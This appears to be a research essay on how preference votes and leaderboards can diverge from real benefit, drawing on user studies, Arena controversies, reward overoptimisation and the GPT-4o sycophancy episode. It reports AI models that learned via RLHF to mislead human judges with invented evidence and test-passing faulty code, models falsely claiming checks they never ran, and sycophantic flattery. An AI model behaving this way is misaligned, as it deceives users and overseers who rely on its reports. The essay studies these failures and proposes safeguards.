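If 70% of people succeed with the answer they preferred and 60% succeed with the one they rejected, $V$ is 10 percentage points, and people's preferences contain useful information about what helps them. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on $V$ is about nine points, and halving it takes 800 in each. A $V$ near zero could mean either that people can't tell which answer is better or that the two answers are equally good.

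### Planorama

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, using an interface called Planorama. They asked 126 people to answer maths and trivia questions with the help of step-by-step plans written by language models. Each of the 300 questions had two plans, neither of which gave the answer. For a question about where the first tsar was born, the first step might be to find out who the first tsar was.

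Before starting on a question, participants saw both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The program then gave them one of the two at random. They followed it a step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to answer. The twelve most accurate and fastest participants each won $50, so people had a reason to aim for the accuracy and speed that the researchers were measuring. Participants made 5,584 comparisons and used a plan 4,388 times.

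Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. A plan might therefore look good only because stronger participants happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues corrected for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of exam questions and the skill of the people taking the exam together. In their version, each combination of question and plan has a difficulty $\beta$ and each person has a skill $\theta$. The chance of a correct first answer is

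$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma\big(\gamma(\theta-\beta)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function that turns score gaps into win rates in the Bradley–Terry model, and $\gamma$ measures how much skill matters for that item. With $\gamma$ at 1, someone with a skill of 0.5 has a 62% chance of success if the difficulty is 0 and a 38% chance if it is 1. The model also predicts how long correct answers take, which rises with difficulty and falls with skill. Of the two plans for a question, the one with the lower difficulty counts as more helpful. Simple averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

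The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time in maths and 56% in trivia. Guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same question as the participants, scored 59% in maths and 56% in trivia. Six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. In trivia, all six were better at predicting which plan people would prefer (60% to 66%) than which one would help them (51% to 53%). A chatbot trained with one of these reward models might learn to write plans that people like but that have little effect on how well people do.

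These figures probably understate how well people chose. Each plan was used only about seven times, so the labels for which plan was more helpful must sometimes be wrong. If people picked the better plan 60% of the time and the labels were right 70% of the time, people's choices would match the labels only 54% of the time ($0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=0.54$). With about 150 questions in each subject, the margin of error is also around eight points.

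In a second comparison, which doesn't depend on those labels, people who got the plan they had preferred were about as accurate and as fast as people who got the one they had rejected, so $V$ was close to zero. With more than 4,000 uses, a gain in accuracy of about five points would probably have shown up. This result is also evidence against the idea that people know what suits them personally even when the majority's choice is a poor guide.

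Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair led to noticeably better results than the worse one. But they seem to have used the same results to decide which plan was better. If so, chance alone would produce a gap even between equally helpful plans, so it is unclear how much the plans really differed. They could check by using half of the results to pick the better plan and the other half to measure its advantage.

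People tended to choose plans with fewer steps. In maths, the number of steps had no detectable connection with success. In trivia, shorter plans did help, but preferring them wasn't enough to make people good at choosing overall.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan, and found that some flaws appeared only in use. One question asked which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Most people preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when someone tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time. In a basketball problem, most people preferred a plan that added up a player's season total and then divided it by the number of games, perhaps because that method was more familiar. Only 30% of those who used that plan got the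 right answer at the first attempt, while everyone who worked game by game did. The plans themselves were mostly correct. In a sample of 100 failed attempts by people and AI agents, most errors came from carrying out a correct step badly, which a fact-checker looking at the plan would not have found.

### Software developers

Most people's work is very different from a quiz with a three-minute limit. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied programmers doing their real jobs. Their trial compared working with and without AI tools, so it tested what people believed about AI rather than how they voted between two answers.

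The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and when the study was over they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI. (The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, and the lower figure corrects for that.)

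The developers judged time reasonably well in general. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged the difference that AI made, which nobody can observe on a single task, because a developer who fixes a bug with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

The result applies to a narrow group using tools that are now old. These developers knew their code so well that there was little for an AI to tell them, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and METR (2026) published the results in February:

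| Developers | Tools | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the original 16 | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks the true savings in the second trial were larger than this, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. If AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest, and the developer holds back that third, the trial will find no effect.

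METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. Anyone who wants to check preferences against outcomes faces the same problem, because random assignment requires people to accept the option they like less, and fewer people will agree to that when their preference is stronger.

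### Students

In both Planorama and the METR trials, the outcome came within minutes or hours. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which people could use an answer without benefiting from it. In autumn 2023, they ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. A teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised on problems, and then they took an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

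The researchers varied only the practice period, assigning whole classes to one of three conditions. Some students had their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers had also supplied it with correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. Adding the estimated effects to the average scores of students without a chatbot gives the following marks:

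| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice marks by about half and lowered exam marks by about a sixth. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks almost unchanged.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 working paper, suggests that exam marks fell because students relied on GPT Base and skipped the effort that would have taught them something. The researchers think this is more likely than students having learned the chatbot's mistakes. GPT Base was correct only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", for each problem. But if students had learned its mistakes, their marks should have fallen most on the problems it most often got wrong. Errors of logic, by far the most common kind, had no clear effect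 of this sort, although errors of arithmetic may have had a small one.

The students who had used GPT Base did not think they had done worse in the exam or learned less than they would have without it. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better, though they hadn't. If the researchers had relied on a satisfaction survey, they would have found no sign of the harm.

The exam came right after the practice, so the experiment can't show whether the students with GPT Base would have caught up or fallen further behind by the end of the year. It also took place in one school, with a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but students would still be tempted to ask it for the answer. FutureEd, an education think tank, describes a working paper from June 2026, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body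 of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking.

### Personal advice

Researchers may have no test to show whether advice about a quarrel helped, but they can at least ask people what they intend to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They were studying sycophancy, here a chatbot's habit of telling users that they acted well.

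Two of the experiments used made-up dilemmas based on posts to an internet forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose cases in which the forum's verdict was yes but GPT-4o's answer was no. Participants imagined being the person who wrote the post and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version to take the user's side and another to challenge them.

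In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic version were about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right. They were half a point less willing to apologise, try to put things right or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated the replies about half a point higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects on people's judgments were larger in the made-up dilemmas. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

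The research therefore suggests that answers that take people's side get higher ratings but make people less willing to make peace. Developers who train on such ratings risk making the problem worse. This danger became public in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. Such answers are also common. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,000 forum posts whose writers had been judged to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

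The experiments have no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from sycophancy making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. The researchers found that readers often took neutral replies as support. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, and someone who feels vindicated then may still try to make up a few days later. Although the forum's readers had agreed about who was at fault in the made-up dilemmas, nobody knows who was at fault in the real ones, because the chatbot and the researchers heard only one side.

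### Where preference and benefit agree

In other studies, people liked what helped them. An experiment with fewer than 200 Harvard students in an introductory physics course compared an AI tutor with their usual class. According to KQED's *An AI tutor helped Harvard students learn more physics in less time*, they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, and reported a better experience. If asked to vote between the two, they would presumably have picked the one that taught them more. The study was small and the students were unusual. Kestin, the researcher behind it, told KQED that the tutor would be best used to introduce a topic before class, not to replace the class.

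Programmers' preferences also show some agreement with how much an AI assistant helps them. *The RealHumanEval* (2024) compared how fast people coded with several assistants and how often they accepted each one's suggestions. They coded faster with GPT-3.5 than with the small model CodeLlama-7b, and accepted more of its suggestions (15% compared with 9%). They were also faster with the larger CodeLlama-34b than with CodeLlama-7b, but accepted only 5% of its suggestions. Acceptance rates therefore rose with speed in one case but not the other, though the difference between 5% and 9% could be due to chance. CodeLlama-34b's chat replies were slightly slow to appear, and its suggestions seemed to take less account of the surrounding code, which may have put people off.

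METR's second trial gives a more direct test, because the developers again made forecasts before finding out whether they could use AI. TFD (2026) reanalyses the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, compared with 6% across all tasks. The difference could easily be noise, since METR's own intervals are wide. If it is real, developers had some idea of where AI would help. Those whose refusal to work without AI spoiled the trial may also have had good reason to prefer it for their own work.

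Even the Turkish students' beliefs contain some useful information. They overrated both chatbots, but they gave GPT Tutor more credit than GPT Base, and it did leave them better prepared for the exam. This matters for leaderboards, which compare one AI system with another and never with a textbook or with working alone. Suppose people overestimate the benefit of any chatbot by the same amount $b$. If the true benefits of two chatbots are $u_1$ and $u_2$, people's impressions differ by

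$$(u_1+b)-(u_2+b)=u_1-u_2,$$

so their mistake about chatbots in general has no effect on which one they prefer. The METR developers could likewise have been wrong about whether AI saved them time and right about which tool was best. The bias does damage when it is larger for one answer than for the other. Flattery is the obvious case, since it raises the rating of the answer that contains it.

Few studies measure both preference and benefit, so it is hard to say how often the two agree. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got maths hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. That is good evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show whether learners would have preferred those hints to a worked answer. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support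 Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*, 73% of the students who prepared with a chatbot said that it had a high or very high impact on their knowledge, compared with 38% of those who used traditional materials. The students who used GPT Tutor in Turkey were also pleased with their progress, but self-reports like these don't measure how much students learned.

### Why a vote can miss the benefit

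The Planorama participants wanted to answer quickly and correctly, and the researchers asked them which plan would help them do that, so their mistake was in predicting what would help. An evaluator can sometimes fix this by asking people to vote after they have used an answer, when they know, for example, that the search returned the wrong page. If the later votes match the outcomes much better than the earlier ones did, people can judge the answers but needed to use them first.

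But hindsight isn't always enough. The METR developers had spent many hours with AI tools and still misjudged whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down. They knew how each task had turned out, but had nothing to compare it with. To judge correctly, they would need to see results for both options, such as their own average times on similar tasks with and without AI. Once an evaluator has measured those results, asking people to vote adds little.

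GPT Base helped students at first and harmed them later. A student who voted for it at the end of the practice period would have been right that it helped with the practice problems. An outcome measure can mislead in the same way as a vote. Had Bastani and colleagues stopped at the practice scores, they would have reported that GPT Base raised performance by 48%. An evaluator therefore has to consider when the benefit should appear and measure it then. That may be the same evening for a recipe, but years later for career advice. An evaluator who can't wait that long will have to rely on an early sign and explain what evidence connects it to the later result.

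Cheng and colleagues' experiments raise a problem that better-informed voters wouldn't solve, because some of the people affected by a chatbot's answers don't vote on them. A man who has fallen out with his flatmate over the rent may feel better for hearing that he did nothing wrong, and may even be better off if it saves him an awkward apology. The flatmate is left worse off and has no say in which chatbot the man uses. On Daniel Hausman's account of preference as evidence, the man's vote might be good evidence about his own welfare, but it is no evidence about the flatmate's.

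Outcome studies can also miss effects on other people. Cheng and colleagues asked only one side of each quarrel, so their results suggest harm to other people without measuring it. Becker and colleagues counted the hours that developers spent on their own tasks but not the time that colleagues spent reviewing the code. To include such effects, an evaluator has to follow up with the other people affected. For example, the evaluator could ask the flatmate a month later whether the two are on speaking terms, or record how long reviewers spend on each piece of code.

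### Who chooses the outcome

All these comparisons assume that the researchers measured the right thing. A defender of votes can reply that the user had a different goal from the experimenter and so made no mistake.

After the METR trial, which measured time, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, the AI coding tool that METR had given them. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Some of them may have been happy to take a little longer if the work was easier. This would explain why they kept the tool, but not why they mistakenly thought they had been faster.

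Their employers may not want speed either. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked the question. METR attributes the gap to people taking on tasks because AI makes those tasks quick, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project doesn't really need. A trial that counted finished tasks would treat the dashboard as a gain. The survey's weaknesses include a response rate of about 2% among people METR emailed, and METR suspects that many answers are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

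The median respondent to the same survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and partly because an employee's extra output mostly benefits the employer. Still, the question shows how an evaluator might let people weigh speed, ease and enjoyment for themselves. METR proposes a more convincing version that would actually take the tools away from some participants.

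The objection has some force for the Turkish students, because marks from both the practice period and the exam counted towards their final grades. If the two parts counted equally, a student with GPT Base would average about 34%, and one with only books and notes about 30%. A student who cared about grades and not about maths would have been right to want GPT Base. Bastani and colleagues treated the exam as the measure of learning, and most teachers and parents would agree, but that is a judgment about what school is for. Many of the students might share that judgment if asked at the start of the school year instead of halfway through a hard problem.

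The choice of outcome is most open to dispute in personal advice. Willingness to apologise is good in someone who has behaved badly, but it may be part of the problem for someone whose partner bullies them, and a chatbot that encouraged it then would do harm. Cheng and colleagues say in the 2025 preprint of their study that they don't aim to define ideal behaviour for a model, because it will vary between people, situations and cultures. Their made-up dilemmas partly answer the objection, since a large group of strangers on an internet forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong. But the users of one forum are no more neutral than any other group about how families and friends should treat each other.

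An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by asking people what they want before they see any answers, then checking whether the answer they preferred served that goal. The exam is a suitable test for a student who says "I want to understand this", but not for one who says "I need to hand this in tonight". When people have several goals, it's better to report the results for each separately. A developer learns more from "slower but less tiring" than from a single score, which requires the evaluator to decide how to weigh time against tedium.

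Balepur and colleagues are strong critics of relying on preferences, but they warn that training AI only on what helps people could become paternalistic. They suggest that developers can still adapt helpful answers to each user's taste. If two plans work equally well and a user prefers the shorter one, there is good reason to provide it.

Asking users for their goals doesn't settle how to weigh the interests of other people. The man who has quarrelled with his flatmate may say that he wants to win the argument, and a chatbot that helps him do it serves his stated goal. Whether that counts as a success depends on how much weight the flatmate's interests get, and neither the man nor a company that wants him as a customer is well placed to decide that alone.

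## Guarding against systems tuned to win votes

Votes can be good evidence of a chatbot's quality until developers start competing for them. Suppose longer answers about tax tend to be better because they include the exceptions. Voters who favor length will usually pick the better answer. But if a developer trains a chatbot to write at length about everything, length no longer indicates that an answer covers the exceptions, and those voters end up rewarding padding. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers rely on them for control.

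Developers can raise a system's score by selection (testing several versions and publishing the one that scores best) or by optimisation (training the system to score higher). Selection inflates the score through luck, and scoring the chosen version again with fresh votes removes that inflation. Optimisation changes the system itself, sometimes for the worse, and fresh votes from the same kind of voter may not reveal the decline.

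### Publishing the best of several versions

Suppose a company privately tests ten versions of a chatbot that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,400. Their measured scores differ by chance, with a standard error of 10 points, which is about what 1,200 votes for each version would give. If the company publishes only the highest score, it will on average report about 1,415, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The gain grows slowly with the number of versions:

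| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Only fifteen points separated first and tenth place on Arena's text board in early September 2026. Entering near-copies of a system can also distort a Borda count, but picking the best-scoring version distorts the ranking even if the rejected versions never appear on the board.

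New votes correct the error, and they do so faster if the old votes are discarded. If Arena collects 1,200 new votes after the release and pools them with the first 1,200, about half of the 15-point gain remains, whereas counting only the new votes reduces the expected gain to zero.

Versions usually differ in ability as well as luck. Suppose their true scores also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten would then score about 22 points above the average, and 11 of those points would remain however many new votes were collected. Those 11 points reflect a real ability to win votes, which may or may not come from better answers.

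### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Singh, Nan and colleagues (April 2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Arena of letting a few companies select their scores in this way. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few comparisons, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*.

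The researchers collected comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for unreleased models. They found 27 private versions from Meta on the main board shortly before the company released Llama 4, and 16 more on the image board. Google had 10 on the main board, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none.

They also tried the method themselves. They entered the same small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different labels. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

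LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the confidence intervals of the two identical entries overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism. A company that saw both results would publish the higher one, 1,069, so choosing between entries raises the published score even when they differ only by noise.

LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, several times larger than voting noise. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The arithmetic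 behind the table gives about 14 for that case, so LMArena's figure is roughly right if the versions are equally good.

The two sides also disagreed about who could test privately. Singh and colleagues thought only some companies knew they could enter several versions. LMArena answered that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any company could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it promised to "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple versions, which suggests the old rules hadn't made this clear.

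### Who gets the data

Private testing also gives companies conversations to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data on Arena and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. Companies with more versions on the site see more prompts, and Arena also showed some companies' models more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with 3.3% for Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy them more.

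These conversations can help predict future votes because visitors sometimes repeat earlier prompts. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To see how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. GPT-4o then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, all three scored between 64% and 67%, and the copy trained without Arena data scored highest.

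LMArena pointed out that the test used a fixed set of prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues had chosen the set because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but Goodhart's law applies here too, and a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The MMLU scores show that the extra data didn't teach the model more facts, but its chat answers may still have improved, since a model that has seen more real requests may well have learned to handle them.

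Finally, Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, though it had listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the mix of prompts changes. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one kind and 20% on the other. When D was retired before the second kind became common, B's score included its early wins over D but not the losses that would have followed, and the final ranking changed. The researchers chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that retirement can change the ranking but not how often it does.

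### Llama 4 Maverick

One of Meta's private versions had caused a scandal before the study appeared. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison reproduced, gave an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version", enough for second place on the leaderboard. People could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes that version's answers as longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson replied that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", according to The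 Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. Picking the best of 27 equal versions adds about 20 points to the score, and the 17 points between Cohere's identical entries spanned only four models. Meta had apparently built a version that voters really preferred, but people choosing a model couldn't download the version that earned the score. On a composite of other benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released model 15th of the 101 models Epoch was tracking at the time. The two lists cover different models, but this suggests that the released version was a respectable model that hadn't been tuned for Arena's voters.

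### What Arena changed

After the study, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten could therefore have kept its 15 points without warning to readers. In September 2025, LMArena closed this gap by adding a "preliminary" tag to every model tested anonymously before release, as its *Leaderboard Changelog* records.

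Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Maverick problem. A company that wants a score listed before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has retested it. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

Companies can still select the version that scores best, because the rules let them test several, see the results privately and withdraw any they like, without disclosing how many they tried. The preliminary tag lasts until there are "enough" fresh votes, but the rules don't set a number or cover whether votes from before the release still count. If Arena pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, the score keeps 60% of any boost that luck gave it in the old votes.

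### Training on the score

Choosing the highest-scoring of several equally good versions of a system makes it look better than it is, but doesn't make it worse. Training on a reward model's scores can lower the system's quality, because a reward model only estimates what people prefer. It gives some bad answers high scores, and training pushes the system toward those answers.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how this happens. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true quality of the answers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained a language model to score well on the smaller ones.

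The smaller models' scores kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL drift from the starting model, the quantity that RLHF usually penalises. For reinforcement learning, true quality relative to the starting model closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where its slope, $a-b-b\log d$, is zero. With invented values of $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, quality rises to about 1.8 at $d=4.5$, then declines, and by $d=12.2$ the model is no better than when it started. Beyond that point it is worse, though its reward is higher than ever.

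The shape makes sense if the easy gains come first in training. An early chatbot can raise its reward by answering the question and finishing its sentences, which people really want. Once it does both reliably, a growing share of the remaining ways to raise the reward exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. The usual penalty on drift worked much like stopping training early, and did not improve the quality the model reached at a given distance from its starting point. These were small models by today's standards, and the "truth" was itself a model, so the formula may not fit human judgments of modern chatbots. But the experiment showed that a developer who watches only the reward can't tell when to stop training.

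Human judges also make mistakes that a system can learn to exploit. For the 2024 paper *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, people were more likely to approve the models' answers, but the answers were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to select or invent evidence for wrong answers and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tended to run.

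Newer evidence from widely used systems is less controlled. In Arena's factuality data, most companies' models had become more popular without becoming steadily more factual. Tuning for votes could explain this, but the models may also have become clearer or more useful. In October 2026 Arena reported on 90,000 sessions in which 27 models carried out real tasks for users. Alignment had improved from one generation to the next, but leading models still sometimes claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. Such claims win approval from people who don't check them, as the faulty programs did in 2024. The sessions don't show whether training on approval caused the false claims.

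In the same month, Arena also reported training an image model, FLUX.2-dev, on five million of its votes and on rewards for meeting written criteria. The model rose to second place on Arena's leaderboard for generated images. Much of a picture's value depends on whether people like it, so the higher rank may reflect a real improvement. That would be harder to claim for a model trained in the same way to answer medical questions.

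### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of optimisation going wrong in a popular product is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

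OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory feature may also have made the problem worse in some cases.

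A small change in the mixture can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 lower than an honest one on the main signal but 2 higher on thumbs, and the thumbs signal has weight $w$. The flattering answer's overall advantage is

$$-(1-w)+2w=3w-1.$$

At $w=0.3$ this is −0.1, and at $w=0.4$ it is +0.2. In the idealised model of training from the opening section, with $\beta=10$ and an even split at the start, the chatbot would flatter 27% of the time at the lower weight and 88% at the higher one. OpenAI hasn't published its actual weights, so this example only illustrates how a modest change in weight can make flattery the more common behaviour.

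Before launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and none of the launch checks tested for it. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

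The user trial was poorly suited to catching the mistake because OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If the training had taught the model to win thumbs-up ratings by flattery, more of them in the trial would only have confirmed that the flattery worked. In its first statement, OpenAI also admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum. A user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan, then regret relying on it when the rent is due.

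OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some volunteers try new versions early and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good. The last change matters most, because the people who decided to launch had heard the testers' doubts and went ahead anyway.

### Arena's customers

Arena now earns its money from companies that care about its rankings. In September 2025 it began selling AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations of how models perform with its users. By June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026).

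Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has defended this arrangement by calling the public leaderboard a "charity" that the paid business supports. Companies can't pay to appear on it or to be removed from it, according to Web Directions' *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision*. Arena also publishes its ranking software and part of its data, so outsiders can repeat some of the calculations. Singh and colleagues present no evidence that a company bought a higher rank.

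Arena's conflict of interest lies in decisions that the published data doesn't cover: how many private versions a company may test, how often to show its models and how strictly to punish a case like Maverick. Constantin notes that customers pay for what they use rather than by subscription, so a large developer unhappy with such a decision could quickly spend less. The product is also partly a guide to what voters like, which a developer can use to make better answers or more appealing ones.

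Arena has responded to that last worry by saying that helping models suit millions of people's preferences is a good thing, The Decoder reported in 2025. This is reasonable for poems about goldfish. But for questions about eviction law, votes are at most evidence of quality, and helping a developer win them makes them weaker evidence.

### Rigged votes

A company or its fans could also cast votes in bad faith. Hiding the models' names makes this harder, but many models are recognisable by their phrasing and layout, and anyone who recognises a favourite can vote for it whenever it appears.

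Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in November 2026 was worth only about 90 wins. Someone rigging the vote can't choose which models appear, so if their favourite appears in one comparison in 20, they need about 1,800 comparisons to give it 90 wins. That is tedious for one person but easy for a program or a group of employees.

An evaluator can limit the number of votes from one account and check whether the heaviest voters favour a model far more than everyone else does. A simple way to check is to remove the most active 1% of voters and refit the scores. If a model's score drops sharply, it depended on a few people, who may have been cheating or just enthusiastic. These measures won't catch a campaign spread over thousands of accounts, so the evaluator also has to look for other signs, such as a burst of new voters who all favour the same model.

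### Catching it early

Honest selection is the easiest form of tuning to correct. An evaluator can discard all votes cast before the release and collect new ones. If that would take too long, the evaluator can make a rough correction based on how many versions the company tried. The correction would be about 13 points for the best of 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each. Willison wants leaderboards to publish the number of versions tried, along with the scores of the unreleased ones. A high score is more convincing if the company's other versions also scored well than if the other 26 were mediocre.

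The evaluator can also compare the model's score before release with its score from fresh votes. A drop of 10 or 20 points is expected if the first score was partly luck. A much larger drop suggests that the company has released a different model, so the evaluator should compare the two versions' answers to the same prompts. If there is no drop, voters do prefer the model, and the evaluator still has to find out why.

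An update may win more votes because its style has changed. If its answers are also twice as long, the evaluator can have an editor shorten them without removing any content, then hold the vote again. If most of the advantage disappears, people were voting for length. When a model's developer has had access to Arena's conversations, it also helps to score repeated and new prompts separately, since a large advantage on the repeated ones suggests that the developer has trained on them.

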